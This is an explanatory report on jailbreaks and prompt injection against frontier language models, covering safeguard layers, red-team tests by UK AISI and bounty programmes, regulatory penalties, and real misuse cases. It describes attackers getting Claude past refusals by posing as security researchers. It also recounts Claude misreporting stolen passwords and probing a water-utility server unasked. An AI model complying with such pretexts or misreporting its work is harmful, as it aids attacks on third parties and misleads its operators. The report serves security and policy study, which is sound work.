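# Insecure frontier language models: jailbreaks after release, penalties for developers and government patching

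## What it means for a released model to be insecure

A frontier language model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time for reading and writing text, including computer code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and release most of them as closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's or a partner's servers. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers use training, filters, monitoring and account checks as safeguards, because a model that helps a programmer find a bug can also help an intruder exploit it. A released model is insecure when people can get around those safeguards, or when an outsider can make the model act against its user.

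By that standard every released model is insecure to some degree. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. The possible harm has also grown. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" on its own scale of cyber risk, which means that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Three months earlier the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after a report of a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It remains unclear what a government can reasonably demand of companies that cannot make a model fully robust.

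### The layers of safeguards

Refusal training changes the model itself, using examples to teach it to decline dangerous requests and answer ordinary ones. Refusal training alone does not stop every jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent.

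Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that run alongside the main model and inspect the user's request, the draft answer, or the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). When a classifier flags a request or answer, the system blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model. An early version at Anthropic added 23.7 percent to computing costs and, Anthropic reported, raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percent. Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, is much cheaper to run and refused 0.05 percent of requests in real use.

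Monitoring works mostly after the fact. In 2025 Anthropic described running more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks that the live ones might have missed. The developer's policy determines what happens after a detection. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible sequence for a hypothetical developer: a temporary suspension after repeated suspicious requests, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human review and a report to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. OpenAI also uses a less drastic measure, in which Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

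Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. If refusal training stops 90 percent of an attacker's attempts and a classifier stops 99 percent of what remains, one attempt in a thousand gets through. (Those numbers are invented, and the multiplication is optimistic, since a request disguised well enough to fool the model may well fool the classifier too.)

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

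A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. The attacker is the user, and the harm falls on third parties, such as a hospital whose records the attacker encrypts with the model's help.

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one forbidden request or a few, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of them. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks because an attack usually takes many steps and an attacker needs help with most of them.

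Specialists define "universal jailbreak" differently. Clymer and colleagues require a mechanical procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as if it had no safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attackers had to get answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's, and after more than 1,700 hours nobody had succeeded. Anthropic's 2025 wording requires only detailed answers to "the majority of questions within a domain". A technique that got such answers to six of the eight questions would fail the eight-question test but might still meet the 2025 wording, so legislators who use the term in a statute will have to choose a definition.

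In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the user is the victim rather than the attacker. David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has put hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it. If the model obeys, the recruiter gets a bad shortlist and honest candidates lose interviews. The more the model can do, the more damage an attack can cause. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. A user who sees only the model's final answer may never learn of the attack.

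The terminology is loose here too. OpenAI also refers to "direct" prompt injection, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions. That is closer to a jailbreak, since the user is the attacker.

### Patching a model and patching software

A patch is a change made after release that closes a known weakness. In ordinary software, programmers can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the site's database runs it. Programmers fix this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately (a "parameterised query"), so nothing anyone types into that field can run as a command. The fix also blocks injection attacks nobody has thought of yet, and honest users notice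 no difference.

David C argues that language models have no place for such a fix. The model receives its instructions and the untrusted document as one stream of text, and it only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers can train it to give some parts of the stream more weight, but training cannot strictly separate instructions from data. He therefore recommends limiting what the surrounding system allows the model to do, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. Measured results have improved since he wrote. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 found no successful injection in 129 browser scenarios. However, a finite set of scenarios cannot provide the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query does.

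Jailbreaks pose a similar difficulty because the boundary between allowed and refused requests is learned from examples, not written down as a rule that an engineer could correct. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company wrote rules about what its biology classifier should block and allow, produced training data from those rules, and trained the classifier on the data. The resulting classifier approximates the rules. Better data makes it more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, so the boundary "remains exploitable", in the words of *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

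Developers therefore usually patch a model by training it further. They add the reported attack and its variants to the training data and retrain, which shifts the boundary between similar requests that the model refuses and those it answers. Some variants will still get through, and some harmless requests that resemble the attack will now be refused. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 had both effects. According to the company's own figures, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

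Developers sometimes deliberately accept false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, to make a model safer. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin, and it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It then spent several weeks rewriting rules, consulting experts and retraining, after which the system handed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. False positives therefore need not be permanent, but making a safeguard more precise takes longer than putting a broad one in place.

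The difference between language models and other software is easy to exaggerate, since all software has flaws and some software patches break things. Closed models are in one respect easier to patch, because the developer changes the model or classifier on its own servers and every user gets the new version at once, whereas a software patch doesn't help customers who never install it. A legal deadline for issuing a patch is therefore quite practical for a closed model, but a legal requirement that the patch work completely is not.

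### A thousand attempts

Go back to the safeguards that let one attempt in a thousand through. An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.1 percent and *n* at 1,000, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent. That chance passes 50 percent at roughly 700 attempts and reaches 95 percent at about 3,000. The attempts need not come from one person. A hundred people trying ten times each give the same 63 percent, and with ten thousand attempts in total, at least one success is close to certain. A popular model can therefore have safeguards that stop 99.9 percent of attempts and still have a jailbreak in circulation.

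Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for prompt injection against a late-2025 model. Attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time at one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred. Independence would predict about 38 percent within ten and more than 99 within a hundred. The likely reason for the gap is that some targets fall quickly while others resist however many times the attacker tries. The gap is smaller for the newer Opus 5. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reported success rates of 0.2 percent at one attempt and 2.0 percent within fifteen, where independence would predict about 3. The formula can also underestimate success over repeated attempts, because an attacker who learns something from each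 refusal has better odds on later attempts than on the first.

Monitoring and bans limit *n* without changing *p*. Suppose the developer bans an account after 20 blocked requests. One account gives the attacker about a 2 percent chance of succeeding, and reaching 63 percent takes 50 accounts. If getting past the identity checks takes two hours per account, the attacker spends 100 hours on that alone.

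Clymer and colleagues build their estimate of risk on this kind of cost. Their testers keep their accounts during the main trial, but each would-be ban adds time to the tester's score, and a separate team measures how much time by trying to beat the identity checks. The total enters a simple equation:

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*).

Here *r* is the number of dangerous requests the attacker gets answered, *Q* is the number an unhindered attacker would make per day, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading safeguards to get those *r* answers. The two *p*'s are the attacker's chances of carrying out the whole plan with and without safeguards. If a plan needs 30 days of questions and evasion adds 60, the attacker's chance of success after 90 days is the same as it would have been after 30 days with an unprotected model. On this account, safeguards work by delaying attackers until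 they give up. Any estimate of how many would-be attackers would persist for 90 days is a guess, and the paper describes its model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Bans are limited in two ways. Once somebody has found and posted a universal jailbreak, other users can use it without repeating the search, so protecting the public then depends on how fast the developer notices and patches it. In prompt injection, the attacker may have no account to ban, because the account being used belongs to the victim.

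### What a government could penalise, and with what

A government can penalize the developer of an insecure model for the flaw itself, for releasing the model carelessly, for repairing it slowly, or for the harm that results.

A law that penalised the existence of a flaw would be simple to write, but it would catch every developer. By the thousand-attempts calculation, some flaw is nearly inevitable in any popular model, so developers would in effect be penalised for releasing one. The law would also discourage them from paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, since each report would be evidence against them, and it would reward wide safety margins that make models less useful to ordinary users. Whether a flaw exists can also be disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch and that the company denied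 it was one. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argued that what matters is how severe a breach is and how fast countermeasures follow. That seems right, at least for flaws that unlock little.

Under a rule against careless release, a regulator examines what the developer did beforehand, including whether it paid skilled people to attack the model (red-teaming), for how long, and what it did about the results. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated threshold, and not release a model if the case fails. A regulator could penalise a developer for having no safety case or for releasing a model whose case failed. Because of the uncertainty just mentioned, a developer's documentation can look diligent and still be wrong.

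If insecurity is defined by slow repair, someone has to set a deadline, counted from when the developer learns of the flaw. Clymer and colleagues allow one month but admit that the figure is arbitrary. In their simulation, with example settings, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so repair within a month was soon enough. A month would be far too long if an attack needed only a few days. The law would also have to define what counts as repaired, given that "over 99 percent" may be the best answer available.

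Resulting harm is the most familiar basis for penalizing developers, because courts already make people pay for damage they cause. But this basis doesn't cover near misses, and it requires proof of uplift, meaning how much the model added to what the attacker could have done with other available tools. That proof may fail if a dozen other models would have given the same help.

The instruments are a separate choice:

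- A fine, or civil penalty, is a sum set by statute and owed to the state whether or not anyone came to harm. Legislators can attach it to any of the four.
- Damages go to the injured, normally through a court, and so come only after harm.
- A licence is permission that the developer must hold before release. A regulator can set conditions, refuse it or revoke it, which suits a concern with careless release.
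- A withdrawal order takes the model out of use, as happened in effect to Fable 5. It is fast and blunt, it cuts off legitimate users along with attackers, and it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
- The government can also do repairs itself. Its testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can search for jailbreaks and report them, and CNAS suggests that government help harden the systems that a jailbreak puts at risk. Retraining a closed model is another matter, because only the developer, or someone the developer lets in, can change it.

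## Tests of closed models by government institutes and outside researchers

Developers cannot prove that a model's safeguards work, so they ask skilled people to try to break them. The results are hard to compare because testers try to unblock different kinds of request, some see far more of the safeguards than a real attacker would, and the developer often decides what counts as a success. Developers also publish many of the results themselves in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, even when a government institute did the testing.

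### Anthropic's classifier trial

In January 2026, Anthropic reported one of the best-documented tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It offered bounties to outside testers with help from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. Each tester looked for one strategy that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a marking scheme for each question, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic called a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, and universal only if it worked on all eight.

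The testers attacked four versions of the classifiers. The first version assessed questions and answers separately. The second, an "exchange classifier", assessed each answer together with its question. The third used a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to assess whatever the small one flagged. The fourth replaced the small classifier with a check on the main model's internal activations, which took very little compute.

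| Version | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Two-stage with activation check | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one serious flaw took 30 hours to find. Because they found only one, the improvement over the first version is less certain than the rates suggest. If the final version were as weak as the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries, but about 12 percent of the time they would find one or none by chance.

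That single flaw also casts some doubt on the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak. It worked on at least six of the eight questions, which may well be enough to count as universal under Anthropic's older majority definition.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage version, using automated tools and what Anthropic describes as substantial effort. Nobody in the programme found one in 569,000 queries. The final version could have the same weakness, because a bounty programme that finds nothing shows only that its testers failed with the tools and reward they had.

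### UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In April 2026 UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious cyber queries, and UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop one technique that got the model to produce forbidden content for every query. The technique also worked in agentic sessions, where the model uses tools to carry out a long task in many steps.

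OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final set-up blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified, but those attacks were different from the institute's. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.5 without independent confirmation that the repair worked. For a rule against careless release, the missing retest matters more than the six hours, because a regulator can require a developer to wait for a retest but cannot require a model to withstand every expert.

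OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes much heavier testing, in three separate efforts. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. UK AISI tested in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks so that OpenAI could fix them before the next round.

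OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak found by the automated search on CyberGym, a benchmark of software-vulnerability tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0 percent, and further repairs reduced it to zero for that attack.

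UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing up to the card's publication in July, often within hours. Some worked for long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's skill. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

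OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers information that a criminal would not have. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, had the exact wording of the policy that the monitor applies, and saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees only whether an answer arrives. The tests show that someone with a good view of the safeguards could find weaknesses, but the hours UK AISI spent are not an estimate of how long a criminal would need.

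### Did UK AISI find a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5?

Two accounts of jailbreak testing on Claude Fable 5 seem to conflict. CNAS writes that, according to Anthropic's system card, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations (one question and one answer) within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. Puresource News reported at the launch that more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing had turned up no universal jailbreak, and that outside security organisations had not found one either.

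Both accounts can be true because they concern different properties of a jailbreak. CNAS distinguishes universality (how many different requests a jailbreak unblocks) from depth (whether it works for a single answer or throughout a long task). Extending a jailbreak from single answers to agentic work makes it deeper, but not necessarily more universal. CNAS never calls the Fable 5 jailbreak universal, but mentions it immediately after the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so readers could easily assume that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in both models.

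The organisations also use the word differently:

- Anthropic has usually counted questions. In its first classifier trial, which the programmer Simon Willison described, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden queries, and only a technique that worked on all ten counted as universal.
- CNAS requires that the same added text work across many requests, possibly in unrelated fields.
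- OpenAI requires success across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each.
- Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI researcher, defines universal jailbreaks as those that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model.

Davies's definition of a universal jailbreak includes depth, so a jailbreak that worked throughout a long hacking task could meet his definition but not Anthropic's, which counts questions. The accounts show that UK AISI got past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, first for single answers and then for longer work. It would be wrong to cite the episode as a second case like GPT-5.5's, because the accounts do not establish that the technique worked on most forbidden cyber requests.

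Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 calls breaking the model's cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That summary is harder to reconcile with the finding, because it gives readers little indication that a government team had broken through in hours, even if only narrowly. The report from Amazon researchers that led to the model's withdrawal was a separate finding.

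### Comparing the developers

Most of the difference between Anthropic's 1,736 hours and OpenAI's six may come from the subject matter, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards are hundreds of times stronger. Anthropic's trial covered weapons of mass destruction, and UK AISI's published successes against OpenAI were in cybersecurity. Very few ordinary users need detailed help with nerve agents, so a classifier can block the topic broadly while inconveniencing almost nobody. Programmers, however, routinely look for bugs, and a request to find a flaw reads the same whether the sender means to fix it or exploit it.

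OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this explanation. On a deliberately hard set of examples, its monitoring system flagged 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of the high-risk cyber cases. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI found that persistent experts could make the model itself fail on biology requests, but that the accompanying classifier identified the most serious of these jailbreaks.

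UK AISI's cyber tests allow a somewhat fairer comparison, since the same institute attacked both companies' models. It took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked in agentic sessions on GPT-5.5, but days to find one on Fable 5. That suggests Anthropic's cyber safeguards resisted attack longer on the kind of task that matters most. The evidence is thin, though, because there is only one result per model, and the comparison holds only if the testers had similar access to both.

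Any advantage Anthropic had came with more interruptions for users. According to Puresource News, at least 95 percent of early Fable 5 sessions ran without the system handing a request to a weaker model, so the safeguards may have interrupted up to one session in twenty. The weapons classifiers in the January trial refused one query in 2,000, though the true gap is smaller than those two figures suggest because a session contains many queries. Anthropic later loosened one restriction for Claude Opus 5, a model less able to exploit vulnerabilities. The company says Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that it lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities.

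Anthropic made the same exception for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more interruptions than with Opus 5. Anthropic also says there that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This is a narrower claim than "no universal jailbreak" because it does not rule out less serious ones. OpenAI's refusal rate for Astra doesn't help with a comparison either, because it covers the model alone, on test cases that OpenAI chose.

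Other evidence suggests that developers differ widely. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, already public techniques. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Their article is an argument for better reporting channels and gives this result in one sentence, without the models' names or the hours involved, so it cannot be used to rank developers. But if public techniques were enough for two of the four, at least two developers had left known weaknesses unfixed, which is much closer to carelessness than losing to a government team with inside information.

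Davies compared models' scores on capability benchmarks with their resistance to jailbreaks and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. He attributes gains in resistance to engineering investment. If he is right, a developer whose models fall behind has probably invested less in preventing jailbreaks, and a regulator could reasonably ask why.

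A proper comparison would give every model the same requests, first plainly and then in disguise. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, have built such a test for MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They apply known attacks to 264 requests in eleven categories of harm and measure how much the share of unsafe answers rises. The first edition covers eight open-weight models and no closed ones, so it cannot rank OpenAI against Anthropic. It would also miss the agentic failures that UK AISI found, because it tests only single questions with single answers.

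The benchmark's early problems still matter for any law that would rely on test scores. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than they gave to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have been robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused because the wording looked like a jailbreak. They also found that the language models they used as judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. A fine based on a difference of a few percentage points would often penalize developers for measurement error.

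### Are attacks becoming more expensive?

For a while, models were clearly getting harder to jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies reports what are probably the same results as a rise from ten minutes to seven hours. UK AISI's experts still jailbroke every system they tested.

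The 2026 results do not show the same rise. Jailbreaking GPT-5.5 took six hours, and jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 often took a few hours each despite OpenAI's much larger testing effort. The times in Anthropic's trial did not rise steadily either. Universal jailbreaks took 27 hours on average for the first version and 100 hours for the exchange classifier, where only one was found. But high-risk flaws took 33 hours on average for the two-stage version and 30 hours for the final version, where only one was found.

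Safeguards may still be improving even if the time needed to break them stays flat, because attackers have improved too. OpenAI notes that its outside red-teamers carry their knowledge from one launch to the next. According to CNAS, UK AISI developed an automated method in February 2026 that refines an attack using only the responses an outsider can see. Safeguards that took seven hours to break before that method and those that took six hours after it may differ considerably in strength.

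Hours of expert work are also a poor measure partly because some testers find much more in an hour than others. The bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, while UK AISI found at least a narrower one in hours. A developer could reach an impressive number of hours by hiring many mediocre testers.

Privileged access makes attacks look easier than they are. Testers usually work without the threat of a ban, and some of them see how close each attempt came. Anthropic's trial allows a rough estimate of this effect. Testers of the final version sent about 114 queries an hour, so the one who succeeded after 30 hours had probably sent around 3,400. Suppose an outsider needs the same number and the safeguards block every one. As in the earlier example, each account is banned after 20 blocked requests and takes two hours to replace. The outsider then goes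 through about 170 accounts and spends 340 hours replacing them, so the 30-hour attack takes 370. These assumptions overstate the delay, since many queries in such a search would not be blocked, but even a quarter of those 340 hours would nearly quadruple the attack time.

With automated search, an attack that once took a week of skilled labour may take an afternoon of setup and some spending on computing. A regulator can then learn very little from expert hours and more from the number of queries. A program that learns from its failures has to fail many times, and a developer that monitors patterns across accounts can notice those failures. OpenAI says it will keep running its own automated search after release, which gives it some chance of finding a flaw before an outsider's program does.

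Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using a set of graduate-level science questions. The model normally answered 74.2 percent of them correctly, but only 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under the other, because disguising the text to get past the classifier also confused the model. An attacker relying on such answers to make a weapon would be wrong much of the time. The 2026 cyber jailbreaks mostly avoided this loss of accuracy, as OpenAI's 83.0 percent and UK AISI's findings both show. In that respect, attacks on cyber safeguards seem less burdensome than the older attacks on weapons safeguards, even if the hours spent on them suggest otherwise.

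A useful test report would therefore state what access the testers had, how many queries they made, how much computing they used and how good the answers were, as well as the hours taken. Manufacturers already rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attacker with a specified set of tools. Regulators could ask developers for similar ratings, provided that someone other than the developer picks the attacker and the tools.

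### Can a model be made fully resistant?

The usual argument that a model cannot be made immune to jailbreaks is that the model or its classifier learns which requests to refuse from training examples, and possible inputs vastly outnumber any set of examples. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different messages only 20 tokens long. Nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of them. The model or classifier will presumably misjudge some of the rest, and an attacker can search for those.

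No amount of testing can certify a model as secure, because the untested inputs will always outnumber the tested ones. This does not prove that a usable jailbreak exists, or that an attacker could find one without more effort than it is worth. A classifier's learned boundary could happen to be right wherever it matters. The inputs it misjudges may also be extremely rare, or so garbled that the model gives a useless answer.

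A model that refuses everything is also a trivial counterexample, because it is fully resistant. Maple and colleagues describe a system that does nothing as "vacuously safe". The claim therefore has to be about useful models, which face a second difficulty unrelated to learning. If a defender and a thief send exactly the same request to find a flaw in a program, even a perfect reader of the text could not tell them apart, so better training will not solve the problem. Checking who the user is can help, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their most permissive settings for vetted customers.

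The stronger claim, that every useful model can in practice be broken, rests on experience. Davies reports a 100 percent success rate across the systems in his survey. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and Anthropic wrote in January that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. Both companies would profit from saying the opposite, so their statements deserve some weight, but they are generalisations from a few years of work on a young technology.

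The best evidence on the other side is the final row of Anthropic's table, which lists no technique that worked on all eight questions in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000, the standard 95 percent upper limit when there are no successes (three divided by 198,000). At that rate, a million attempts by equally able people would produce about fifteen successes. Outside experts broke the preceding version after the bounty hunters had failed to, so the final version seems more likely than not to have an undiscovered universal jailbreak.

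Improving safeguards is still worthwhile. Between the first and last versions in Anthropic's trial, the cost of running the classifiers fell by more than 96 percent and refusals in real use fell from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, while testers found fewer flaws per query. In cybersecurity, however, Anthropic has had to accept higher costs or more false positives to make its safeguards more robust. OpenAI cut one attack's success rate from 10 percent to zero before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and they reject Google's position that fixing such problems takes long-term effort.

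A developer can therefore fairly say that it could not have made its model unbreakable, but this does not excuse leaving the model open to techniques that were already public or skipping a retest after a serious failure. Both are choices, and a regulator can check for them without first settling whether perfect security is possible.

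## Real attacks that used or targeted released models

Penalizing developers for insecure models means assuming that insecurity does harm. A case of misuse isn't enough to show this, because the attacker may not have needed to bypass a safeguard, or might have done the same damage with another model. Public reports describe many cases of misuse, but they are much less clear about which attacks depended on a jailbreak, and there is little evidence about what the attackers could have done otherwise.

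### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into what Anthropic calls "a handful" of them.

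Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests and hid the full scope of the operation from the model. This counts as a jailbreak, though apparently a much less elaborate one than those professional testers develop. Anthropic doesn't report how long the deception took to work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. For example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human supervisor spent two to ten minutes. People did the rest, including the most important decisions: choosing the targets, approving each break-in and deciding what data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

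The resulting damage is hard to assess. All the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. The company does not name the victims, estimate the value of the stolen data or publish technical indicators that other firms could use to look for the same intruders.

Anthropic's monitoring caught the campaign because the activity was sustained, and by then the attack was well under way. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them and notified authorities and affected organisations. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. A law with a repair deadline would have to specify which of these steps meets the deadline, since the bans took days and the new detection systems were still prototypes when Anthropic published its report in November.

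### The Mexican government breaches

In the best documented case of 2026, an attacker used Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, was searching online for traces of active attacks when it found long conversations with Claude that the attacker had left in the open. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported Gambit's initial finding that the attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the number of records is not the number of people affected. Gambit later counted nine agencies breached between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

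Anthropic confirmed the jailbreak, which is unusual for a developer. Its representative said that the attacker kept probing Claude until it complied, and that Claude still refused some requests afterwards. The attacker had claimed to be doing authorised security research. Claude initially responded with the objection that an honest researcher would have no reason to hide their actions, but the attacker changed approach and succeeded.

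Claude Code then executed about 75 percent of the remote commands sent to government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. A second security firm, Dragos, examined more than 350 files from the attack, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as the "primary technical executor". Claude's largest script had 17,000 lines, and Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours. The techniques were old and publicly documented.

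During the attack, Claude identified a server at Monterrey's water utility that connected the office network to industrial equipment, although the attacker had not asked about such equipment. It then tried a long list of passwords on the server, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the water controls.

The scale of the theft is less certain than the attack itself. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to dramatize the case. Dragos's work and Anthropic's confirmation make it very unlikely that Gambit invented the attack, but they don't verify the figure of 195 million records. Gambit also said it was unclear what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen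 identities.

As far as published accounts show, Anthropic acted only after Gambit came forward, so the monitoring that caught GTG-1002 seems to have missed a lone attacker for weeks, or at least failed to stop one. Anthropic banned the accounts and said that it feeds examples of such misuse back into Claude. It also pointed to Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, which includes probes that can disrupt misuse.

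OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. But Gambit said ChatGPT had advised the attacker on moving through networks and avoiding detection, and Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed collected data and written it up in Spanish. These accounts could all be accurate if OpenAI identified only the requests its models had refused.

### Russian-speaking attackers

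Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks for hacking, but they describe no case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail on Russian-speaking attackers and covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

One Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50020, had a history of breaking into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. A separate group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt any that was recognised. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity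 records from a North African government body.

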